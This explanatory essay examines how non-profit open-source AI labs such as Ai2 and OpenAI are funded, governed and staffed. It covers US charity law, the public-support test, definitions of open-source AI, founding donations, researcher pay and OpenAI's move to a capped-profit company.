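# Non-profit open-source AI labs: founding donations, governance and the recruitment of researchers

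## What makes an AI lab non-profit, and what makes it open

A non-profit open-source AI lab is a research organisation that builds AI models, has no owners, gets most of its money from gifts and grants, and publishes much of what it makes. The best-known are the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle in 2014; OpenAI, which began as a charity in San Francisco in 2015; and Kyutai, which three donors launched in Paris in 2023. Such labs compete for staff and computing power with companies that can sell shares, and it is unclear whether donations and charitable status can sustain open research against that competition.

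Whether an AI lab is non-profit is separate from whether it is open, since a company may publish everything about a model, including its training data, while a charity may publish nothing.

### A body without owners

A non-profit lab may take in more than it spends, but it may not hand the surplus to anyone. Economists call this the nondistribution constraint, and Fisman and Hubbard (2003), in *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments*, take it as the defining feature of non-profits. In the United States, the constraint comes with section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which exempts charities from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) explains in *Inurement/private benefit* that none of a charity's net earnings may go to a person with a private interest in its activities, and that the charity may not operate for the benefit of its creator or the creator's family.

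Ai2 had revenue of $205.8 million and expenses of $145.4 million in 2024, according to the tax returns that the news organisation ProPublica collects in *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. The lab kept the difference, which a company could have paid out as a dividend, and seems to have spent most of it on equipment. The book value of its land, buildings and equipment rose from $3.5 million to $63.5 million that year, according to the copy of the return at the data site Siviq. The lab may pay its staff large salaries if the pay is reasonable for the work, but they cannot own part of the lab.

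The legal scholar Henry Hansmann's classic explanation for choosing a form that rules out investors is that it earns trust. Buyers who cannot judge quality for themselves may prefer a seller with no profit to gain from cheating them. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, objects that the theory has aged, since rankings now tell students a good deal about universities, while dental practices are mostly for-profit even though patients can hardly assess them. The post puts more weight on an enterprise's stated purpose. Hansmann's account still explains fairly well why donors might prefer a non-profit AI lab. Donors to public research have trouble checking what their money bought, and the ban on distributing profits blocks the most obvious way of diverting it.

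### Boards, donors and enforcement

A non-profit has no shareholders, so its board of directors has the last word, and in many charities the sitting directors choose their successors. Directors owe the organisation a duty of care (they must inform themselves before deciding) and a duty of loyalty (they may not use the post for their own gain), and many states add a duty to keep to the purpose in the charter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that much of the value of these duties comes from barring directors of OpenAI's non-profit from weighing stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety.

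The people a charity serves generally cannot sue it for neglecting them, and enforcement is left to the state attorney general. OpenAI (2020), for instance, had to renew its registration with California's Registry of Charitable Trusts and pay the state's Department of Justice a fee. Charity Navigator's *Openai Inc* page carries a warning to donors about a January 2025 press report that California was investigating the lab's conversion to a for-profit company.

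The IRS enforces the tax rules. Its strongest sanction is to revoke a charity's exemption, as it did in *Determination Letter 202448014* (2024) after finding that more than an insubstantial part of a charity's earnings had gone to a private person. Gifts to that charity stopped being deductible, so the sanction hurt the charity as well as the insider. Publicity also helps with enforcement. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* (2025), a charity's annual return is generally open to public inspection, so outsiders can look up what Ai2 pays its executives. But the United States has almost 1.4 million public charities, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Decoding the Public Support Test*, and a board that drifts from its mission without enriching anybody is unlikely to attract an official's attention.

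Donors have more influence over a lab, but fewer rights, than the law's language suggests. A donor may restrict a gift to a stated purpose, pay it in instalments, or take a seat on the board. Ai2's tax return for 2024, for example, lists Jody Allen, the founder's sister, among the directors. A donor may not take a share of the surplus, reclaim a completed gift at will, or run the lab as an arm of a private business. In most states, someone who gave without written conditions has no standing to sue over how the lab spent the money. In practice, a donor's influence comes from deciding whether to give again, and a lab with only one donor is always subject to that influence, whatever its bylaws provide.

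### Companies with a public purpose

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose. It has shareholders and may pay them dividends. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose stated in the charter.

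Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance investors' returns against other interests, but this duty is weakly enforced. A director satisfies the duty with any informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would approve the decision. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, even though their own returns are part of it, and they must hold, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the shares (or $2 million worth in a listed company, if that is less). The intended beneficiaries have no claim. A charity's directors, by contrast, answer to an attorney general who represents the public.

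| | Non-profit lab (US charity) | Ordinary company | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Nobody | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Who appoints the board | Usually the board itself; sometimes members or a donor, if the bylaws say so | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Sources of capital | Gifts, grants, loans, fees | Shares, loans, sales | Shares, loans, sales |
| Staff equity | None in the lab | Common | Common |
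| Duty to publish | No general duty to publish research, though a charter or grant may create one; tax return public | None for research | None for research; a report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years |

A non-profit can also own shares in a company. Eldar and Orberg describe "enterprise foundations", non-profits that hold controlling stakes in businesses such as Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex. OpenAI has had a company under its non-profit since 2019. Delaware forbids a non-profit corporation without stock from merging with a public benefit corporation, so a charity that wants such a company has to hold shares in it or sell it assets.

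### The public-support test, with one dominant donor

US law sorts 501(c)(3) organisations into public charities and private foundations, and being a private foundation is less convenient. According to an IRS (2008) rule-making notice, an organisation is a private foundation unless it fits one of the listed exceptions. Schools and hospitals fit automatically, but a research lab usually has to show that its money comes from the public.

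Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), at least a third of a lab's support over five years must come from government, the general public or other public charities. Total support excludes what the lab earned from its own charitable work. Any one private donor's gifts, together with those of close relatives and controlled companies, count as public only up to 2 percent of total support, but the total includes the full amount. Government money has no such cap if it pays for something of public benefit and doesn't simply buy the agency a service.

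Take an invented lab with $500 million of support over five years, so that the 2 percent cap stands at $10 million:

| Source | Received | Counts as public |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | $440 million | $10 million |
| Federal research grants | $30 million | $30 million |
| Two companies, $12 million in cash each | $24 million | $20 million |
| Small donors | $6 million | $6 million |
| Total | $500 million | $66 million |

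Public support comes to 66/500, or 13.2 percent, short of the required one third. Raising more small gifts would barely help. If the founder's share of all support is *s*, and every other dollar counts in full, the public fraction is (1 − *s*) + 0.02, which reaches one third only if *s* is at most about 69 percent. This founder gives 88 percent. With the other gifts unchanged, the lab would need roughly $171 million in federal grants, rather than $30 million, to pass.

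A lab with at least 10 percent public support can also argue from "facts and circumstances" that it is publicly supported. The Code of Federal Regulations' *26 CFR § 1.170A–9* (2014) gives several examples. An art museum founded by a family gets only 25 percent of its support from small gifts and the rest from endowments. It passes because it keeps soliciting the public, draws more than 300,000 visitors a year and has cut the family to less than a fifth of its trustees. A public garden that received both its grounds and its endowment from a single benefactor gets 5 percent of its support from members. It fails despite its independent board and many visitors, because the regulation does not allow those factors to be considered below 10 percent. For the invented lab at 13.2 percent, the composition of the board could therefore decide the outcome. Its publishing record could too, because regularly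 publishing studies that universities or the public widely use counts in a research institution's favour.

A new organisation is treated as a public charity for its first five years if it can reasonably expect to pass the public support test. After that, a lab that fails the test becomes a private foundation. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, an ordinary, grant-making foundation must distribute 5 percent of its assets a year, may generally hold no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock, faces stricter rules on dealings with insiders, and pays a 1.39 percent tax on investment income. Its donors can deduct gifts only up to 30 percent of their income, compared with at least 50 percent for gifts to a public charity. A foundation that does its own research can qualify as an operating foundation, which has somewhat different rules.

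Ai2, which Charity Navigator listed as a publicly supported charity, filed the public charity's return for 2021 and 2022 but the private foundation's return for 2023 and 2024. Siviq's copy of the 2024 return has the operating-foundation box ticked. ProPublica's record gives no reason for the switch. The most obvious explanation is a failed public support test, since the lab got 99 percent of its revenue from contributions and had one very large benefactor. The switch cost little in tax, $163,998 in 2024. A Getholdings profile, *The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, shows a new IRS ruling from August 2025 and labels the lab a public charity, so Ai2 may have switched back.

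For a non-profit that controls a valuable company, the 20 percent limit on private foundations' shareholdings would be a much bigger problem than the tax. That explains the interest in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, in which the legal scholar Ellen Aprill argues that OpenAI's non-profit still qualifies as a public charity after the restructuring of October 2025.

### The French forms

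France has several non-profit legal forms rather than a single equivalent of the 501(c)(3). An *association* under the law of 1901 is a group of members who pursue a common purpose and may not share profits. A *fondation reconnue d'utilité publique* (a foundation officially recognized as publicly useful) requires donors to commit assets irrevocably and the state to approve it by decree. The *fonds de dotation*, or endowment fund, dates from 2008 and is much quicker to create because founders file a declaration with the prefecture, the state's local office. The fund can then collect private gifts for work in the general interest. Companies can also set up a *fondation d'entreprise* and commit money to it over a fixed number of years.

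### Kinds of funding

Headlines about founding gifts usually give the amount publicly pledged, which can differ from the amount received for years. Even tax returns don't clearly separate the two. Under the IRS instructions, a charity that uses accrual accounting reports the present value of a multi-year grant in the year the donor makes it, and subtracts the loss later if the money never comes.

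An endowment is capital that a lab invests to live on the returns. It offers the most independence but costs the most to set up. Ai2 would have needed an endowment of about $2.9 billion to cover its 2024 expenses at a spending rate of 5 percent a year. No lab can raise that much in small gifts, so a large endowment normally requires a very rich founder, and the lab then gets much the same result on the support test as the garden did.

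Core funding is money that a lab may spend as it sees fit. According to Siviq's copy of the tax return, all of Ai2's $81.5 million in net assets at the end of 2024 was free of donor restrictions. A project grant pays for approved work and usually requires reports to the funder. Government project grants help a lab meet the support test, but a lab that depends on them has to build what a committee has approved.

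Companies sometimes donate compute, the processor time needed to train and run models. Under the IRS instructions, charities do not count donated services or the donated use of equipment as contributions, so free processor time from a cloud company would not add to a lab's public support, whatever its value. Time on a government's supercomputer may count, unless the government offers it free to the general public.

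### Degrees of openness

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A model is most closed when a company offers it only through its own servers. Users send in text and get text back, and the company can change or withdraw the model at any time. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further, but they may know almost nothing about the data used to train it. A fully open model is released with its weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Researchers can then trace the model's behavior to the data it learned from and the stage of training when it learned it.

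Licences and running costs complicate this ladder of openness. A model that only a data centre can run is open mostly in theory. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends treating openness as a gradient, an idea taken from a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman.

Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, told the Associated Press in *AI nonprofit CEO says 'closed nature' of most artificial intelligence research hinders innovation* that open weights such as Meta's are great to have but are not open source, a term he reserves for models where outsiders have "access to every part of the puzzle". He guessed that companies withhold their data because some of it may be questionable and because much of a model's commercial value lies in it. A charity with no product to protect need not worry about losing commercial value, but questionable data is as much a concern for it as for anyone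 else.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, tried to settle what the term means for AI. It released its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in 2024 after two years of work, according to InfoQ's *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (2024). The definition requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To allow this, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

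The dispute starts with the phrase "information about the data", because such information is not the same as the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data by what the law allows. Developers must share data that anyone may redistribute. They must say where to get data that is public but that they may not redistribute, and data that others can buy. They need only give a detailed description of data that nobody may share, such as patient records.

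Critics want the definition to require release of all the training data because, they say, nobody can reproduce a model or properly inspect it without that data. The Initiative replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of medicine, and that people who modify a trained model rarely need the original data. This reply is more convincing about modifying a model than about studying one. A model trained on a hospital's sealed records could meet the definition and still fail Farhadi's test, and a scientist studying why it behaves as it does would have only a description of the data. Others object to a pass-or-fail definition. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the software company Percona, told ITPro, in *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say*, that the Initiative should have described a spectrum.

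Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Olmo from Ai2, Pythia from the non-profit group EleutherAI, and T5 from Google passed. Llama 2 from Meta and Mixtral from the French company Mistral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible licences, or both. BLOOM, which a large volunteer collaboration built, would probably have needed different licence terms to pass.

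## Founding gifts and first hires: the Allen Institute for AI and OpenAI, 2014 to 2019

### Paul Allen's institute in Seattle

Paul Allen had funded AI research for more than a decade before he founded Ai2. In 2001 he brought researchers together to design a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would teach science as a good tutor does, according to Xconomy's *Paul Allen Hires Oren Etzioni for New Artificial Intelligence Push*. In September 2013 he hired Oren Etzioni, a computer science professor at the University of Washington who had founded several start-ups, to lead the new institute.

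Allen modeled Ai2 on his brain research institute, which he had started with $100 million and given another $300 million in 2012, GeekWire reported. Neither Allen nor Etzioni said how much funding Ai2 would receive. Etzioni began with fewer than ten people in the offices of Vulcan, the company that managed Allen's investments and philanthropy. He said he would consider it a huge personal failure if Ai2 ended like Interval Research, an earlier Allen-backed lab that closed in 2000 with little to show for its work.

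Allen wanted a machine that could reason about knowledge rather than retrieve what somebody had written. Markoff (2014), in *Innovators of Intelligence Look to Past*, found 30 researchers working on three projects: computer vision, a tool to help scholars keep up with the scientific literature, and Aristo, a program that took school science tests. Aristo had just answered 60 percent of the language questions on New York's fourth-grade test correctly. Etzioni thought that the neural networks then popular would not get far without older, logic-based methods, and Allen guessed that full AI was probably a hundred years off or more. Neural networks later took over the field, so this approach looks poor in hindsight. But it probably kept Ai2 affordable, because a lab that expected slow progress from better ideas had no reason to match Google's spending on computers.

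The Allen Institute still had to compete with Google for people. Etzioni told GeekWire that deep problems in AI required the same skills that companies used to target advertising. Instead of equity, he could offer researchers freedom from grant applications and product deadlines.

Ai2 also let some of its staff own shares through spin-outs, companies that leave the lab to sell what its staff developed. The Chinese search company Baidu bought the first, Kitt.ai, in 2017. Xnor.ai, which made image recognition run on cheap, low-power devices, left the same year with six employees and $2.6 million from Ai2 and the investment firm Madrona. Apple bought it in January 2020 for around $200 million, according to GeekWire's unnamed sources. Apple never confirmed the price. *Apple buys artificial intelligence startup Xnor.ai* (Reisinger, 2020) reports that the company said only that it generally does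 not discuss such purchases.

The sale benefited Xnor.ai's founders more than the public. The company's software had let Wyze's low-cost security cameras recognise people, but Xnor.ai withdrew from that deal shortly before the purchase. Etzioni stepped down as Ai2's chief executive on 30 September 2022, according to WordDisk's *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, and Intellispect's copy of that year's return lists his pay as $2,635,099. Ali Farhadi, one of Xnor.ai's founders, became chief executive in 2023.

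### OpenAI's billion-dollar pledge

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator (YC), wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought someone other than Google should develop it first. He suggested a non-profit that would hold the technology for the world while paying its researchers as a start-up would. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles this exchange with other messages from Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Most of the messages are public because one side or the other thought they would help its case, so the record is detailed but hardly neutral.

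Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk answered that they had to settle governance before he paid for something that might go in the wrong direction. In November 2015 he also questioned the charitable structure and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them that figure would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide.

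Brockman and Sutskever announced on 11 December 2015 that OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion, of which they expected to spend "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. They named the funders as Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian company Infosys, and YC Research, Y Combinator's non-profit arm. Fortune (2015) reported that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, quoted in ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI said it intended to make its research freely available "on a nondiscriminatory basis" and had no plans for commercial products or joint ventures with for-profit companies.

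Far less than $1 billion arrived. The following figures, in millions of dollars, come from the returns on ProPublica's site:

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Of which salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 14.6 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 13.2 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 | (most staff moved to the new company) |
| Total contributions | 130.5 | | |

That is 13 percent of the pledge. The total roughly agrees with OpenAI's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), which says the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The yearly split is less certain than the total. OpenAI noted in its *Schedule O* for 2018 that a donor had promised $20 million in 2017 and paid in 2018, so the tax return and the lab's accounts place the gift in different years. The returns also leave out discounts on computing, such as Microsoft's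 offer in September 2016 of $60 million of processor time for $10 million.

Accounts differ most over how much Musk gave. Fortune (2023) reported that he wrote on Twitter that year that he had donated about $100 million. On the witness stand in 2026, he agreed that he had spoken of committing up to a billion dollars and put his actual gifts at $38 million, according to the trial report *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026). Some of the confusion is understandable, because money reached OpenAI indirectly. Of the $13.8 million in 2016, $3.8 million was a loan that Altman made and then forgave. The other $10 million came through another charity, to which the Musk Foundation had given that amount.

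Musk seems to have provided most of the lab's money at first. In November 2017 he complained to Brockman that he was providing 70 percent of the cash while people named on the website had contributed nothing, according to notes reproduced in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Seventy percent of the contributions for 2016 and 2017 would be $33 million, which is plausible given his final total of $38 million. By the end of 2019 his share had dropped to about 29 percent because others kept giving after he stopped. Altman testified that the main donors included Hoffman's foundation, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Good Ventures, the games executive Gabe Newell and Amazon Web Services, according to *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. Moskovitz and Newell were not on the December 2015 list.

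Musk sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had broken its commitment to remain a non-profit. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 a jury found he had sued too late, and that the judge agreed, telling the court she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. The jury therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken their founding promises (Michigan Public, 2026).

### Hiring against Google and Facebook

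Musk told Altman three days before OpenAI's launch that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. The most important recruit was Ilya Sutskever, a research scientist at Google, who became research director. The other founding members included John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba, Andrej Karpathy and Diederik Kingma, who came from graduate school. Pieter Abbeel, a professor at Berkeley, joined as an adviser and was soon on the payroll.

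OpenAI's first job offers included a salary of $175,000 a year and a small share in the start-ups that passed through Y Combinator. Nobody can own part of a charity, but staff could hold these shares because they were in other companies. Musk disliked the arrangement because it made the staff's incentives less clear. He preferred a cash bonus that they could convert into YC or SpaceX stock.

On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, was about to make large counteroffers to the entire team. OpenAI raised every founding salary by $100,000 the next day and asked each person to promise to ignore rival offers.

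In a February 2016 memo, Brockman described what rivals were paying. Facebook was paying the engineer Andrew Tulloch $800,000 a year, much of it in stock, and Tulloch was close to accepting OpenAI's offer but worried about the pay cut. Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash. Musk replied that OpenAI should offer more, because it would either get the best people in the world or lose to DeepMind. The table compares the pay Brockman reported at rivals with the pay listed in the tax returns.

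| Researcher | Rival's pay or offer | Pay from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Google: a large counteroffer, amount not given | $1,900,000 in 2016; $748,908 in 2017; $175,000 in 2018 |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google: $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year | $808,243 in 2016 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook: about $1.25 million a year, offered verbally | $508,584 in 2017 |
| John Schulman | DeepMind: $250,000 a year | $275,000 in 2016; $718,728 in 2017 |

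The requirement that pay be reasonable allowed such sums. OpenAI's directors set executive pay by comparison with similar posts elsewhere, and those at Google can pay very well. The founders had drafted an announcement that apologised for low pay, but OpenAI ended up paying Goodfellow, at least, more than his Google package, and in cash.

Most accounts of why people joined come from their recruiters. Altman thought the mission motivated all of them, and Brockman wrote that Goodfellow was not mainly concerned with money but wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area. That may well be true, but Altman still asked Musk for the raises. In January 2018, when Goodfellow was already back at Google, Brockman wrote that the lab was losing people "pretty much only" over pay.

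Karpathy, by contrast, left to join Tesla. According to OpenAI, Musk asked the lab in early 2017 to help fix Tesla's driver-assistance system, and several researchers spent significant time on it before he hired Karpathy. If OpenAI's account is right, a donor and co-chair was using a charity's staff to help his own company, which could conflict with the rule that a charity may not operate for its creator's benefit.

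### How much to share

From very early on, OpenAI's leaders were less committed to publishing in private than in public. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Musk forwarded a message from a correspondent who argued that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that if safe AI proved harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AI, and that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results. He considered it "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

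OpenAI has used this exchange to argue that Musk knew the mission did not require open-sourcing its most advanced AI. The exchange is good evidence for that, but also evidence that the founders regarded openness partly as a hiring tool, to be dropped when it stopped being useful. Donors and recruits who read only the announcement could not have known this. Brockman was franker in March 2016, when a fact checker from the magazine *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He drafted an answer saying that doing so was best in the short term but might not be later, for instance with a dangerous technology.

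The reservation had become policy by April 2018, when the OpenAI Charter committed the lab to publishing most of its research "today" but warned that safety and security concerns would reduce this in future. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing such concerns. None of these messages gives commercial secrecy as a reason to publish less, so we can infer little from Musk's "Yup" about whether he would have accepted secrecy for commercial reasons.

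### From 600 processors to $10 billion

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters of machines helped but mattered less. Sixteen months later he thought computers were the bottleneck, largely because of the lab's work on the video game Dota 2.

Sutskever explained in a June 2017 message that a large cluster had once been useful only for running many experiments, so a university lab could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to use hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train neural networks) for a single experiment, 100 times bigger than one machine could handle in similar time. He credited 95 percent of progress to big, fast experiments and said the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

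In July he turned this into a budget. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, compared with an estimated 100,000 at Google Brain (Google's in-house research team) and 15,000 to 20,000 at Facebook's lab. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 to $6 million to run for a year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware. The Charter later defined AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

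Donors could have met the immediate request, which was about half of what they gave in 2017. The $10 billion was out of reach, at more than 75 times their total donations from 2016 to 2019. The lab's accounts confirm the early part of the forecast. Between 2017 and 2018 its salary bill fell slightly, while its other expenses rose from $14 million to $38 million.

Sutskever also predicted that robotics would be completely solved within three years, and that the lab would solve the problem of adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) by the end of August. Neither happened, so a donor could reasonably have questioned the $10 billion figure, which came from the same set of predictions.

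### The fight over control

After a meeting on 13 July 2017, Brockman noted that Musk thought a non-profit had been right early on but might no longer be, and that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk. A week later, Brockman proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018. When OpenAI's program beat top human players at one-on-one Dota in August, Musk called the win "the triggering event".

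OpenAI's founders could not agree on who would own the proposed for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, hold 50 to 60 percent of the shares and initially control the board, according to OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). In September he had a public benefit corporation registered for the purpose. He wrote that his control would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps 16 members, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence.

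Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time. They argued that a lab founded to prevent an AI dictatorship should not build a structure that allowed one. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motive. They admitted that the prospect of financial returns had kept them from raising the question of control earlier.

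Musk replied within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He wrote that otherwise he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit. Hoffman covered salaries and running costs while Musk withheld his money.

OpenAI went back to relying on donations, but its leaders disagreed about how much they could raise. Sutskever and Brockman thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. In private notes from November 2017, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever still wanted a for-profit company. He wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because it would be a lie if they converted three months later, and that converting without Musk would be "pretty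 morally bankrupt". OpenAI replies that the two men never gave Musk the commitment he was asking for and had resolved to try raising money as a non-profit first.

In January 2018 the founders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Members of the safety team objected, and Musk concluded that OpenAI would lose its credibility if it went ahead. He then told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

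Karpathy, then at Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise money on the scale it needed. He thought publishing might make matters worse, since Google could copy any advance and apply it with far more computers. Becoming a for-profit would bring in investment, he thought, but building a product would take attention away from research, and investors might push OpenAI in the wrong direction. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". Musk forwarded this with approval, but the staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

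### The capped-profit company

By March 2018 Altman was already considering an alternative: investments with returns capped at 50 times the sum invested. Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with the lab, reported that four or five large corporations seemed willing to invest just to get access.

OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed multiple, set at 100 times the investment for the first round, and everything above that belonged to the non-profit. Someone who invested $10 million in that round could receive up to $1 billion. The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Reid Hoffman and the venture firm Khosla Ventures led the first round.

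The founders mainly argued that they had tried donations and could not raise enough. They expected to need many billions of dollars, but in 2018 they had sought $100 million in gifts and raised just under $50 million. Brockman had noticed that the people he approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large" appetite for investing. A company could also give staff shares, which addressed the problem of losing people over pay. Unlike a merger into Tesla or Musk's 2017 terms, this arrangement left a charity in charge.

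Arguments against forming a company had come up inside the lab during the previous eighteen months. Altman told Zilis that Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board, was "irked" by the first plan for a company and might have offered much more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. The disappointing total for 2018 was therefore not a reliable measure of what donors would give, because the largest donor had just left and well-informed people knew that the founders were looking for investors. Brockman had argued in January 2018 that the moral high ground was OpenAI's biggest tool, and that to keep it they must try their best to "remain a non-profit". Karpathy's warning about pressure from investors applied to a capped company almost as much as to an ordinary one, because capping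 returns at 100 times the investment doesn't change the incentives until the company is enormously successful.

Even so, donations would probably not have reached the sums the founders had in mind. Karnofsky's hypothetical $100 million would have covered 1 percent of Sutskever's hardware estimate, and the hundreds of millions the optimists hoped for would have covered only a few percent. Musk, who had good reason to want the charity preserved, told the other founders in December 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that they needed billions a year "immediately or forget it".

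The stronger objection is to the premise that OpenAI had to build the most advanced systems itself. OpenAI asserted in its Charter that it must be at the cutting edge because safety and policy advocacy alone would not be enough. A lab that gave up this aim could have operated on $50 million a year and published its work without trying to compete with Google. Ai2 had made roughly that choice. OpenAI's founders had recruited people and secured Musk's money on the promise of beating Google, and they seem never to have seriously considered this alternative.

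Most of the staff moved to the company, and contributions to the non-profit fell from $33.6 million in 2019 to $2.7 million in 2020.

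## OpenAI's non-profit and the company it controls, 2019 to 2026

### Who controlled the company

The new company, OpenAI LP, began with around 100 people, according to OpenAI (2019). The charity governed it and kept some educational programmes and policy work.

A limited partnership has a general partner, which runs the business, and limited partners, who share in the returns but don't manage the business. OpenAI's investors and employees were limited partners, and the charity controlled the general partner, so the charity's power did not depend on how much money it had put in. The business later became a limited liability company, but TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes much the same chain of control as late as September 2025. The charity owned a managing company, which controlled the business, and a holding company pooled the interests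 of the charity, the staff and the investors.

This arrangement let the charity's board appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Investors and employees also signed documents accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake.

The board's most unusual power was to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which Microsoft's licence would not cover, as VentureBeat explained in November 2023. In principle, six directors could have denied AGI to the company's biggest investor, which hoped for it more than anything else. Microsoft had agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion and became the preferred partner for selling any OpenAI technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license a given technology but had no obligation to.

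Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought Microsoft's interests could directly conflict with those of OpenAI's charity. He told VentureBeat that other charities, such as the Hershey Trust, own businesses outright, so no minority shareholder can object. Casey thought the cap on profits was easy to implement, but that it was much harder to say what managers should do if earning the maximum conflicted with the mission. He also doubted that Microsoft had told OpenAI that OpenAI owed it no duties at all.

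### How the cap on returns worked

According to Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force*, Khosla Ventures invested $50 million at a $1 billion valuation. That would be a 5 percent stake. Under the first-round cap of 100 times the investment, Khosla could receive at most $5 billion, and any return above that would go to the charity. The table shows the split at different company values, assuming the stake stays at 5 percent and pays out all at once.

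| Value of the company | 5 percent stake without a cap | Investor receives | Charity receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $86 billion | $4.3 billion | $4.3 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| $300 billion | $15 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| $500 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion |

The first row matches the price in a share sale planned for late 2023, so even the earliest investors had not reached their cap by then. In reality, each new round of fundraising shrinks existing stakes. If Khosla's had fallen to 2.5 percent, the cap would have taken effect only above $200 billion.

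OpenAI negotiated lower caps individually with later investors. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, quotes Altman as putting the figure in "single digits" by 2021. It also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 7 times the investment would become about 43 times after ten years. Few investments would ever reach a cap that rose so fast, so the reported change would have left the cap formally in place but with little practical effect.

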